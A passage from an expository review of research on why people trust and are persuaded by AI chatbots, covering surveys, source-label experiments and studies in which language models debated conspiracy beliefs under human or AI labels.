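| Belief about the assistant | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is intelligent | .65 | .49 | .36 |
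| It is like a person | .02 | .07 | .34 |

Anthropomorphism was associated with trust in the assistant's benevolence, but not reliably with trust in its ability or integrity, when perceived intelligence was held constant. This control matters because people who found the assistant more intelligent also found it more like a person. Without it, anthropomorphism could have seemed linked to trust in the assistant's ability when perceived intelligence explained the link.

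If the pattern holds for other chatbots, a reader who sees Clara as a person may be more confident that Clara is acting in her interest, but no more confident that Clara knows about medicines. This is a reason to worry about persuasion.

Unlike Clara, however, this panel was labelled "AI Assistant", and people had little chance to interact with it. They rated its anthropomorphism at only 2.6 out of 7 on average. Neither feature that the researchers varied reliably changed how humanlike it seemed, so the differences in ratings came from how people saw much the same panel. The large figure for intelligence and ability is also less impressive than it looks, because "this assistant is intelligent" and "this assistant has the expertise it needs" mean nearly the same thing.

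Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured reliance, which Mao and colleagues did not, in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In the summer of 2024, 410 Americans completed 40 trials in which they judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. They also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. Some of these, such as memory and planning, were aspects of intelligence, and others, such as happiness and guilt, were aspects of what psychologists call experience.

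On average, people rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, or the capacity to feel. Those who rated it more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. The researchers suggest that an emotional adviser may seem volatile or biased.

Rated trust and reliance differed more sharply when it came to beliefs about consciousness. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said that they trusted its advice more in general (r = .25), but they were no more likely to take it, and if anything a little less (r = −.10).

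The advice actually came from earlier participants, who were right 62% of the time, about as often as the people who received it. When the advice conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy did not change. People who happened to get better advice didn't follow it significantly more often. Participants seem to have relied on what they already believed about ChatGPT, as one would expect if they were using a mental shortcut. However, the task was so short that they had little chance to learn how good the advice was.

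This result is ambiguous evidence for the machine account, because intelligence is a human trait as well as a machine one. Someone who says that ChatGPT can reason and plan may be thinking of a powerful computer or of a clever person, and on the broad definition of anthropomorphism, thinking of a clever person is itself anthropomorphic. The result is clearer evidence against the idea that people take factual advice because they think the adviser has feelings. Colombatto and colleagues point out that feelings might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health.

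### How many people trust chatbots

Trust in chatbots is fairly low when pollsters ask about it in general terms. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts trust in news from AI chatbots at 20% worldwide, compared with 37% for most news. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

Only about 10% of people get news from a chatbot in a given week. If those are the users meant, they contribute about 4 of the 20 percentage points, and non-users contribute the other 15 or so. Most people who trust chatbot news would then be people who don't regularly get it. They can't have much experience of chatbot news, so their trust presumably comes from using chatbots for other things, from what they have heard, or from a belief about machines.

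Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Among adults who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

How people rate chatbots' health information depends on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025. Only 18% of those who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found chatbots very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* puts the accuracy figure at 65% for health providers and 7% for social media. Yet when Pew asked a different sample in June 2026 whether chatbots' health information was helpful, nearly all users said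 yes, according to Yam's (2026) *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. "Helpful" is an easier standard than "very accurate", and people can find an answer useful while still planning to check it.

Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, though some of them will have asked about minor problems. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 39% of language model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

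These figures make it unlikely that the positive machine heuristic gives most people blanket faith in chatbots. They are less informative about whether people trust a particular answer. A reader who believes that chatbots often get things wrong can still accept the sentence about painkillers, because nothing on the screen marks it as a mistake.

### Which way the cause runs

Suppose a survey finds that people who see Clara as a person also trust her more. Anthropomorphism may have produced the trust, as in the social account, or the trust may have come first. Someone who has relied on a chatbot every day for a year might begin to speak of it as a colleague because it has been dependable. A good experience may also have caused both. If Clara patiently sorts out a confusing prescription, the reader may conclude that she is both kind and reliable, without either belief causing the other.

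The gap in trust between users and non-users in the Reuters Institute's figures is ambiguous in the same way. People may trust chatbots because using them has gone well, or use them because they already trusted them. Some non-users may also be former users who stopped after bad experiences.

Statistical controls help only with the alternative explanations that researchers have measured. Mao and colleagues controlled for perceived intelligence, but they asked about every belief in one questionnaire, after people had seen the panel. People who were in a good mood or liked the assistant could have rated it higher on both personality and goodwill.

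Their random assignment makes it possible to compare a correlation with an effect, which is rare. People who thought the assistant could do more things also thought it more intelligent, with a coefficient of .60. Showing three functions instead of one raised the impression that it could do many things by .40. If the correlation were entirely causal, the extra functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about .40 × .60, or .24. The measured effect was .13, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out .24, but a designer who relied on the correlation would have expected nearly twice the improvement that the experiment found.

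## Experiments that change the source label on a fixed text

Researchers can avoid the surveys' uncertainty about cause and effect by randomly choosing what to tell each reader about the source. For example, everyone might read the same answer about painkillers, but half see the heading "Answered by an AI system" and half see "Answered by a pharmacist". Because the words are identical, any difference beyond chance in how much the two groups believe the answer must come from what people think of AI systems and pharmacists.

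Suppose 70% of readers accept an answer under an AI heading and 80% accept the same answer under a pharmacist's. The AI heading may have put people off, or the pharmacist's may have impressed them. A third group that sees no heading would help separate these explanations. If 70% of that group also accept the answer, the AI heading probably made no difference. Several of the experiments below have no such group.

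Comparing messages written by AI with messages written by people doesn't isolate the effect of the source label, because the wording differs too. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study of pro-vaccination messages in which readers rated the AI's messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did.

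### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers and predict how well real business students had done. Participants could tie a cash bonus to their own predictions or to those of a statistical model. Those who first watched the model make 15 predictions, and saw the right answer after each one, were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this "algorithm aversion" and attributed it to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake.

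The paper does not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though other researchers have cited it as proof that they do. Participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human, as *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out. The model's errors put people off, as the machine account predicts.

Logg and colleagues then changed only the label. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them the advice "163 pounds", and let them guess again. Half the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it came from people in an earlier study. Both labels were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

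weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would therefore move to about 156 on the algorithm's advice and about 154 on the people's. The algorithm's average was also higher when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result about strangers, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

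These experiments measured reliance, and participants knew nothing about the algorithm except that it was one, so they had to rely on general beliefs about algorithms. Their preference for its advice is therefore good evidence for the positive machine heuristic. But the human advisers were ordinary participants with no special skill at guessing weights. The preference also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

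People's preference for the machine also depends on the task. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) placed advertisements offering advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6% of people clicked on the algorithm's advertisement and 1.8% on the human's. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5% and 2.1%. Castelo and colleagues attribute the difference to how objective a task seems, meaning how much it depends on measurable facts rather than opinion or intuition.

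They also changed how objective a single task seemed. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on an algorithm to predict a stock index was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. But among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36. Making algorithms seem more human removed most of the penalty on the subjective task and hardly affected the objective one. Sundar expected a human-looking interface to weaken the belief that machines are objective, but describing humanlike abilities does not seem to have weakened it.

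Longoni and Cian found a related pattern, the "word-of-machine" effect. People prefer an AI's recommendation when they care about a product's practical qualities, and a person's when they care about pleasure. More recently, *Me vs. the machine?* asked people to rate whether they would rather have advice from an AI or a human on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 63. People favored the AI only for technology and software, at 46, and favored a human most strongly for dating and relationships.

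### Pooling the results

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't need personalisation. To test this, the researchers had coders rate each task on both points, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

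People preferred AI on tasks that met both conditions (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans on the other tasks (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time when d is 0.27, and lower about 64% of the time when d is −0.50.

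MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Health questions could fall on either side. Answering "Can most healthy adults take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" requires no knowledge of the person asking, but the same reader might well want a human to answer "Can I take both with my kidney disease?", which does require it. The reader's own view of the question matters here, and the coders could only estimate a typical person's view.

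The preference for AI was also stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, so people may speak more favourably of a machine than they act towards it.

Other meta-analyses report one overall figure. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from experiments on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments on news and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. Such averages depend heavily on which tasks researchers chose. If 38% of effects came from tasks where d is 0.27 and the rest from tasks where it is −0.50, the average would be about −0.21, although no task would have an effect of that size.

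### People who already believe in machines

If a robot icon works by bringing a belief to mind, it should affect people who hold that belief more than people who don't. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested this in a 2019 paper, *Machine heuristic*, which shares its title with the later paper on the questionnaire scale. They had 160 people book a flight with the help of a chat agent that appeared as either a machine or a human. The agent found a flight and asked for a credit card number.

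People were more willing to give the number to the machine, mainly because of those who already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the type of agent made no difference to the others. The believers were no more willing than the others to give their details to a human agent, so being more relaxed about shopping online does not explain the difference.

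The experiment supports the machine account, but it concerns disclosure rather than belief in a claim. Someone who gives an agent a card number trusts it not to misuse the number, as people trust a cash machine, but need not trust its opinions. Participants also only stated their intentions and did not risk any money.

Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, came closer to testing belief in a claim. They gave 477 people a short article for or against gender-neutral language in German, a contentious subject. Some read that a journalist had written it, and others that a news algorithm had. Among people with an opinion on the subject, the label made no difference, on average, to how credible they found the article.

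Individual readers differed from that average depending on their beliefs about machines. Wischnewski and Krämer asked participants whether work done by machines is objective, unbiased, accurate and free of errors. The more strongly they agreed, the more credible they found the algorithm relative to the journalist. In the paper's regression, the journalist's lead in credibility is 0.95 − 0.22 × the reader's score for this belief, with credibility and belief both measured from 1 to 7. The journalist therefore leads by about half a point among readers who score 2, while the algorithm leads by 0.37 among those who score 6.

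Wischnewski and Krämer conclude that, once one allows for beliefs about machines, people trusted the journalist more. This seems to be a misreading. The 0.95 is the journalist's lead among people who score 0, and the scale starts at 1. At the average score of 3.79, the lead is only 0.12. It seems more accurate to say that sceptics and believers reacted in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out. (Participants also rated machines after they had read the article, so the article or its label may have influenced their answers.)

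### A scientist against a chatbot

The machine heuristic should help a chatbot most where people value objectivity, as they do in science. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted that people would trust a chatbot more than a scientist. They asked 1,059 people in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read equivalent information from either "ChatAI" or a scientist on a service called "Science Chat".

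People trusted the scientist more than the chatbot (5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and found the scientist's information more credible (5.38 to 4.96). They also rated the scientist as more objective, the opposite of what the positive machine heuristic would suggest. The chatbot still scored well above the midpoint of 4, so people didn't reject it.

Perceived objectivity statistically accounted for most of the gap in trust and nearly all of the gap in credibility. But ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were strongly related (standardised coefficient .85), and, as in the surveys, a general liking for the source could explain both.

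Greussing and colleagues also varied how the information appeared. Some participants saw it all at once, and others watched it unfold as a chat with typing indicators. Participants found both sources more objective in the chat, although the researchers had expected the chat to seem more human and so less objective. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a humanlike cue weakens the machine heuristic, though it might only mean that people like to see an answer arrive in pieces.

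In a companion experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources had no meaningful effect on trust. More than half the participants failed a check question about the disclaimer, but the result was much the same among those who passed. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were far more closely related to their trust than the disclaimer was.

### Messages that readers disagree with

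A machine's perceived neutrality might matter more when the topic is healthcare or gun control, where someone making an argument usually has a side, than when a scientist is explaining sunscreen and doesn't obviously have one. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) tested this in *Receptive to AI*, in four studies with about 2,100 people in total. They gave participants messages that argued against the participants' own views and varied only the supposed source.

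In the first two studies, the message was about universal healthcare. One study compared ChatGPT with another participant, and the other compared it with an expert on the subject.

| How the source seemed | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | An expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent on persuading | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

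ChatGPT received better ratings on every measure, even against the expert. Its scores barely changed between the two studies, but the expert seemed considerably more intent on persuading than the other participant had. Expertise may count against a person when she argues for the other side, because readers expect her to argue well and to care about winning.

The third study used a message about vaccination and compared Google's Bard with a social media influencer. People were more receptive to the opposing view when it came from the AI, and more willing to share the message and look for further information. In the fourth study, on gun control, people were more receptive to an AI model than to an advocacy group. They also felt slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer"). The AI was compared with sources that were easy to outperform, since an advocacy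 group exists to persuade people.

The results suggest that an AI label can make people more open to a message. In Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala says the research does not address whether the information is accurate. If people are more open to whatever an AI says, they will also be more open to misinformation.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion rather than openness to a message. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants read that it came from an "expert AI model", read that it came from a human policy expert, or got no information about its source. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the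 message.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label produced 1.04 points less change than the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more. Compared with no label, it produced 0.11 points more change, with an interval from 1.73 less to 1.96 more. The study can't rule out a small effect, but it makes it unlikely that an AI label cancels even a fifth of the persuasion that would occur without a label. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so most had noticed it.

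Among older participants, however, messages with the AI label were about three points less persuasive than those with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues found no evidence that political party, education, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI changed the effect. They did not test whether belief in the machine heuristic changed it, so opposite effects among believers and sceptics may have cancelled out here as well.

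The simplest explanation for the different results is that Lu and colleagues mainly measured receptiveness, while Gallegos and colleagues measured attitude change. If a woman who opposes universal healthcare thinks ChatGPT wrote a case for it, she may read to the end, find it fair, and even send it to a friend without changing her mind. Lu and colleagues do report some evidence of attitude change, but they call it preliminary.

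*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but did not reduce support for the policy it discussed. Labels seem to change what people think of a message more easily than what they think of its subject.

The topics differed too. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that people don't discuss much or feel strongly about. A human expert on importing medicines probably seems about as neutral as a machine, so the AI label gives the text no advantage. On a more divisive topic, the label might have made the text more persuasive.

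Two studies give reason to doubt this. Wischnewski and Krämer's participants found articles they disagreed with no more credible when attributed to an algorithm than to a journalist. The AI label made a difference only when they agreed with the article, and then it lowered the article's credibility. Wang and Huang also found that people judged machine-written news more harshly on social and political topics than on environmental ones. Seeming neutral may give a machine an advantage over an influencer or an advocacy group, but little advantage over a journalist.

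### True answers, false answers and bad arguments

The message in Gallegos and colleagues' study had a much larger effect than the label, which fits the message-content account. But everyone read a persuasive message whose factual errors the researchers had corrected, so the experiment can't show whether facts, arguments or fluent prose changed people's minds. It also had no group that read nothing relevant, so some of the 9.74-point change could come from answering the same question twice.

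*Label Over Logic?* (2026) varied both the label and whether the comment contained logical fallacies. The 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen rated the logical accuracy of fallacious comments at 3.35 under a human label, 2.48 under an AI label and 2.35 with no label.

The last group's ratings suggest that the human label made people more lenient toward bad reasoning, while the AI label barely changed their judgment. Without that group, the results would look like prejudice against AI. Perhaps people assume that another person had a sensible point in mind and fill in the missing step. Participants still rated fallacious comments as less logical than sound ones under every label, so they were paying attention to the content.

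The effect of an AI label may depend on whether the text is true. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts, some true and some false, on subjects such as food safety and heart health. A notice that AI had generated the content lowered the ratings of true posts but often raised those of false ones.

If that result holds up, an AI label makes people worse at telling true posts from false ones. This may be because readers who pay attention to the label pay less attention to the post. Their ratings of true and false posts would then move closer together, whether they think well of AI or badly. The experiment would have found simple aversion to AI if it had used only true posts, and appreciation if it had used only false ones.

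### Which human, which text, which year

These experiments have compared AI with a stranger guessing weights, a travel agent, a journalist, a professor, an influencer and an advocacy group, so a result such as "people trust AI more than humans" means little unless we know which humans. Descriptions of the AI vary too. "An algorithm" and an "expert AI model" suggest different abilities, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the word "expert" may have influenced their results. Our reader would probably trust the grey panel more than an anonymous forum post and less than her own doctor, without any change in her beliefs about machines.

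The results may also depend on the particular text used. Greussing and colleagues tested one explanation of one kind of sunscreen, which most participants thought posed little risk to them. A label might matter more if the advice were alarming or contradicted what participants already thought.

People's beliefs about the labelled sources also change over time. Gallegos and colleagues' findings reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024, and Greussing and colleagues collected their data on the chatbot and the scientist in February of that year. Wischnewski and Krämer's "news algorithm" study is older. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and more people have used them. If people now think AI is better at a given task, the same label could have a different effect, even if the original result was correct for the people who took part.

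The people who read these labelled messages couldn't reply to them either. Even those who watched ChatAI's answer unfold were watching somebody else's chat. Participants couldn't ask questions or object, so they had little besides the label and the text to go on. Sundar's action route applies only in a live conversation, where the chatbot's replies may matter more than anything a person has heard about it.

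## Experiments that change who people think they are chatting with

Researchers can test the effect of a label in a live conversation by having a language model write every reply, but telling some participants they are chatting with an AI and others that they are chatting with a person. In the painkiller case, Clara would answer everyone's questions, but half the readers would think she was software and the other half would think she was a human pharmacist.

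Unlike readers of a fixed text, the two groups see different words, because the model responds to what each person writes. A woman who thinks she is talking to a pharmacist may describe her symptoms at more length or mention her kidney disease, and get different replies as a result. The label can therefore change both the replies she gets and how she judges them. The comparison is still fair, since the researchers assign the label at random and give the model the same instructions, but either change could produce the effect.

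The design also requires deceiving half the participants, and some of them notice because the replies are longer and tidier than a pharmacist could usually type in a few seconds. Researchers may add delays and spelling mistakes to make the replies seem human. They must then decide whether to keep the data from participants who saw through the deception.

### Debating a conspiracy theory

Two of these experiments follow the procedure introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each participant describes a conspiracy theory she believes and gives her evidence for it. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses her description into a single statement, and she rates her belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Anyone who scores below 50 leaves the study, because she doesn't hold the belief the model is meant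 to argue against. The model then receives her reasons and rating, with an instruction to persuade her that the theory is unsupported. They exchange three rounds of messages, which takes about eight minutes, and she rates the same statement again. A control group chats with the model about a neutral topic.

The procedure lets the model respond to the evidence each participant gave, whereas the writer of a leaflet about the moon landings has to guess which evidence readers find convincing.

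In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who debated their conspiracy theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Among believers in COVID-19 conspiracies, the difference was 11.8 points. When Costello and colleagues contacted the first group again two months later, belief had not risen.

The researchers had told everyone that the partner was an AI, so they couldn't say whether people would have accepted the same facts from a person. People who trusted generative AI more also changed their minds more, but belief still fell by roughly ten points among those with minimal trust in AI. People with more trust in institutions changed their minds more too, so trust in AI may partly reflect a general willingness to believe what one hears.

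### An AI tool or an expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to an "expert". The 955 participants each named a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they believed none, some other claim that most experts reject. In both groups, GPT-4o then argued against the claim for two rounds.

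They also varied the model's tone independently of the label. The model wrote in a neutral style in half the conversations and imitated the way a person chats in the other half. Some participants therefore talked to a model that was labelled as an AI but sounded like a person, and others to one that was labelled as an expert but sounded like a machine. Few experiments vary both cues at once. Doing so can show whether a chatty tone helps only when people think it comes from a human, which researchers couldn't learn by changing only the tone of an openly artificial chatbot.

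Neither the label, the tone, nor any combination of the two made a significant difference (all p-values were above 0.25). Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 points for the other claims. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the model persuades people with facts and evidence, and that a human expert who could produce the same facts as quickly and calmly would be equally persuasive.

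They support this with a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favored a model without the label and the tone over a model with them by more than 500,000 to one. The evidence against any single term is much weaker, because this figure covers all six terms that the larger model adds for the label, the tone and their interactions. Spread evenly, it would be about nine to one for each term.

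The experiment could have missed an effect of the label, but the true effect is probably smaller than 4 points. The estimated difference between the two types of belief has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The label also split the participants into two fairly equal groups, so its estimate should be about as precise. On that assumption, a p-value above 0.25 means that the estimated effect of the label was smaller than about 1.4 points, and adding the margin of error gives an upper limit of just under 4.

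That result reflects the effect of the word "expert", though, and not everyone took the expert for a person. In comments at the end, 45% of participants in that condition used language that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If only half of them believed they were talking to a human, a true difference of 6 points between human and AI partners would appear as a difference of 3, which the experiment could have missed. But participants who thought the expert was human changed their beliefs about as much as those who suspected an AI, and excluding the latter didn't alter the result.

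People were also more likely to abandon the study in the expert condition (47.5% compared with 42.7%). If the extra people who left were the hardest to persuade, the expert would seem more persuasive than he was. Boissin and colleagues dealt with this by counting everyone who left as not having changed their minds, and still found no effect of label or tone.

### Vaccines and a more persuasive human

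The most common conspiracy theory in Costello and colleagues' experiments was about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which has little bearing on people's lives today. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) wanted to test beliefs that affect people's health, so they recruited British and American adults who had a negative view of COVID-19 vaccines and had used chatbots before.

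Participants debated their theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew that it was an AI, and others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the deception convincing, Ballot and colleagues wrote backstories for the supposed humans, added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and opened the experiment only during office hours. In both the AI and human conditions, another copy of the model rewrote each reply to sound more human, so that the style would not differ. A control group discussed their experiences with the fire department.

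| Whom participants thought they were chatting with | Average change in belief | Ended below the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI, about their conspiracy theory | −7.1 | 12% |
| A person, about their conspiracy theory | −12.9 | 18% |
| An AI, about the fire department | +0.8 | Under 1% |

The supposed human reduced belief by 5.88 points more than the AI did (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). It made no difference which of the three humans people thought they had chatted with. The difference in how many people fell below the midpoint was not statistically significant.

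Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse, expecting people to feel less pressure from a machine, worry less about losing face in front of one, and see it as neutral. Participants instead found the AI slightly more threatening to their freedom and self-image, and clearly less neutral (d = −0.52). Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds have good reason to think their opponent was fair.

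Within the AI group, people who held the positive machine heuristic more strongly, agreeing with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", saw the AI as more neutral (r = .51) and reduced their belief more (r = .33). As with Wischnewski and Krämer's news readers, the heuristic may help an AI with the people who hold it without giving it an advantage on average. The timing is again a problem. Ballot and colleagues measured the heuristic after the debate too, so a participant who disliked hearing that she was wrong about vaccines might have rated AI lower on every question that followed. How far people saw the AI as an agent that acts on its own intentions had almost no relation to how much they changed their minds (r = .02), which counts slightly against the social account.

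### People who saw through the deception

Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. Because the researchers could remove such people from only one of the two groups, the exclusion can create a difference between the groups even if the label has no effect. There is still a reason to exclude them, since someone who doesn't believe the label hasn't really experienced it.

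Suppose the label has no effect, and six people debate under each label. In each group, four trusting people reduce their belief by 12 points and two people who are suspicious of everything don't change theirs, so the average reduction is 8 points. The two suspicious people in the human-label group then say they think their partner was a bot, and the researchers remove them, which raises that group's average to 12. The two suspicious people in the AI-label group stay in because the researchers told them the truth about their partner, so that group's average remains 8. The human label now appears to reduce belief by 4 points more than the AI label.

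In the real experiment, about 180 people remained in the human group, so the 87 who were excluded made up roughly a third of the original group. If their belief in the conspiracy didn't change at all, putting them back would lower the group's average drop in belief from 12.9 points to about 8.8. The gap between the labels would then be 1.7 points, too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero. If their belief fell by 7.1 points, as it did in the AI group, the gap would be about 4 points. The gap would disappear only if their belief rose by about 5 points, which seems unlikely. The exclusions could therefore explain most of the human's advantage, but probably not all of it.

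Ballot and colleagues found that the people they removed and those they kept had similar initial beliefs, ages and education. The two groups differed in gender, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. None of these measures shows how suspicious or persuadable a person is, and Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants. Recruiting replacements restored the sample size but didn't help with this, because the replacements had to pass the same test.

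### Arguing less with a machine

In another set of experiments, a chatbot was more persuasive when it was labeled as an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes research with S. Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, with a language model that tried to persuade them of the opposite view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to another participant.

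The explanation is that people who argue for their opinion give themselves more reasons to keep it. For example, someone who prefers morning exercise may hear that evening exercise relieves stress, and reply that she finds it easier to motivate herself in the morning. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

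In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is in effect hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Three further results fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers said the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message they couldn't answer. This could help explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that labels on written messages had little effect on persuasion.

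If Tomaino is right, people are easier to persuade when they think of an AI as inflexible. They don't need to think it is accurate or impartial, which is the stereotype Sundar had in mind. Inflexibility is closer to "rigid", one of the unflattering components of Yang and Sundar's scale. A person could therefore have a low opinion of chatbots, decide that arguing with one is a waste of time, and end up agreeing with it.

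The debates about conspiracy theories don't show the same pattern. Boissin and colleagues analysed what participants wrote and found no significant difference between the labels in the use of words that link arguments, although people used a slightly narrower vocabulary under the AI label. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference in counterarguing either, and if anything slightly more under the AI label. But they asked people about their private thoughts, which could include disagreement they never typed, whereas Tomaino and Jung looked at what people typed.

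The importance of the belief could also explain the difference. Few people care much about when others exercise, so they may argue only if it seems worthwhile. Someone who has spent years collecting evidence about vaccines may defend her view whether a person or an AI challenges it. She would already have a motive to argue, whereas Tomaino and Jung had to give their participants one.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbot introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. Support differed between the two groups by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.033. Five weeks later, the difference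 was 0.018 points (standard error 0.038).

The conversation itself raised support by 0.363 points compared with an unrelated video. Allowing two standard errors either way, any effect of the label on support was less than a fifth as large. People were free to argue, and many Americans have firm opinions on the subject, so a large difference in counterarguing should have shown up here.

People may still have responded to the chatbot's social qualities. Chen and colleagues instructed it to listen actively, acknowledge emotions and build rapport by showing vulnerability, whichever identity it claimed. If people respond to such cues mindlessly, the social account and the message-content account both predict that the label would have no effect here.

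### When the adviser gives only an answer

The label can have a large effect when the adviser offers no arguments. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants gave an answer, saw one from an AI or another person, and could then change their own. The researchers labelled each source truthfully for some participants and falsely for others. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the other one contradicted it.

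| Where the answers came from | Labelled as an AI's | Labelled as a person's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Other people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

On average, the AI label raised switching by about 18 percentage points, while answers that really came from the AI raised it by about 3. People seem to have relied far more on their beliefs about AI than on anything they could detect in its answers.

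The AI they were learning from had also picked up a slight human tendency to see sadness and exaggerated it, calling about 65% of the sets sad when only half were. People who knew they were working with an AI began to share this bias. By the last block of trials, they called 61% of the sets sad in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's. When people thought the same AI was a human, the figure rose to only 55%.

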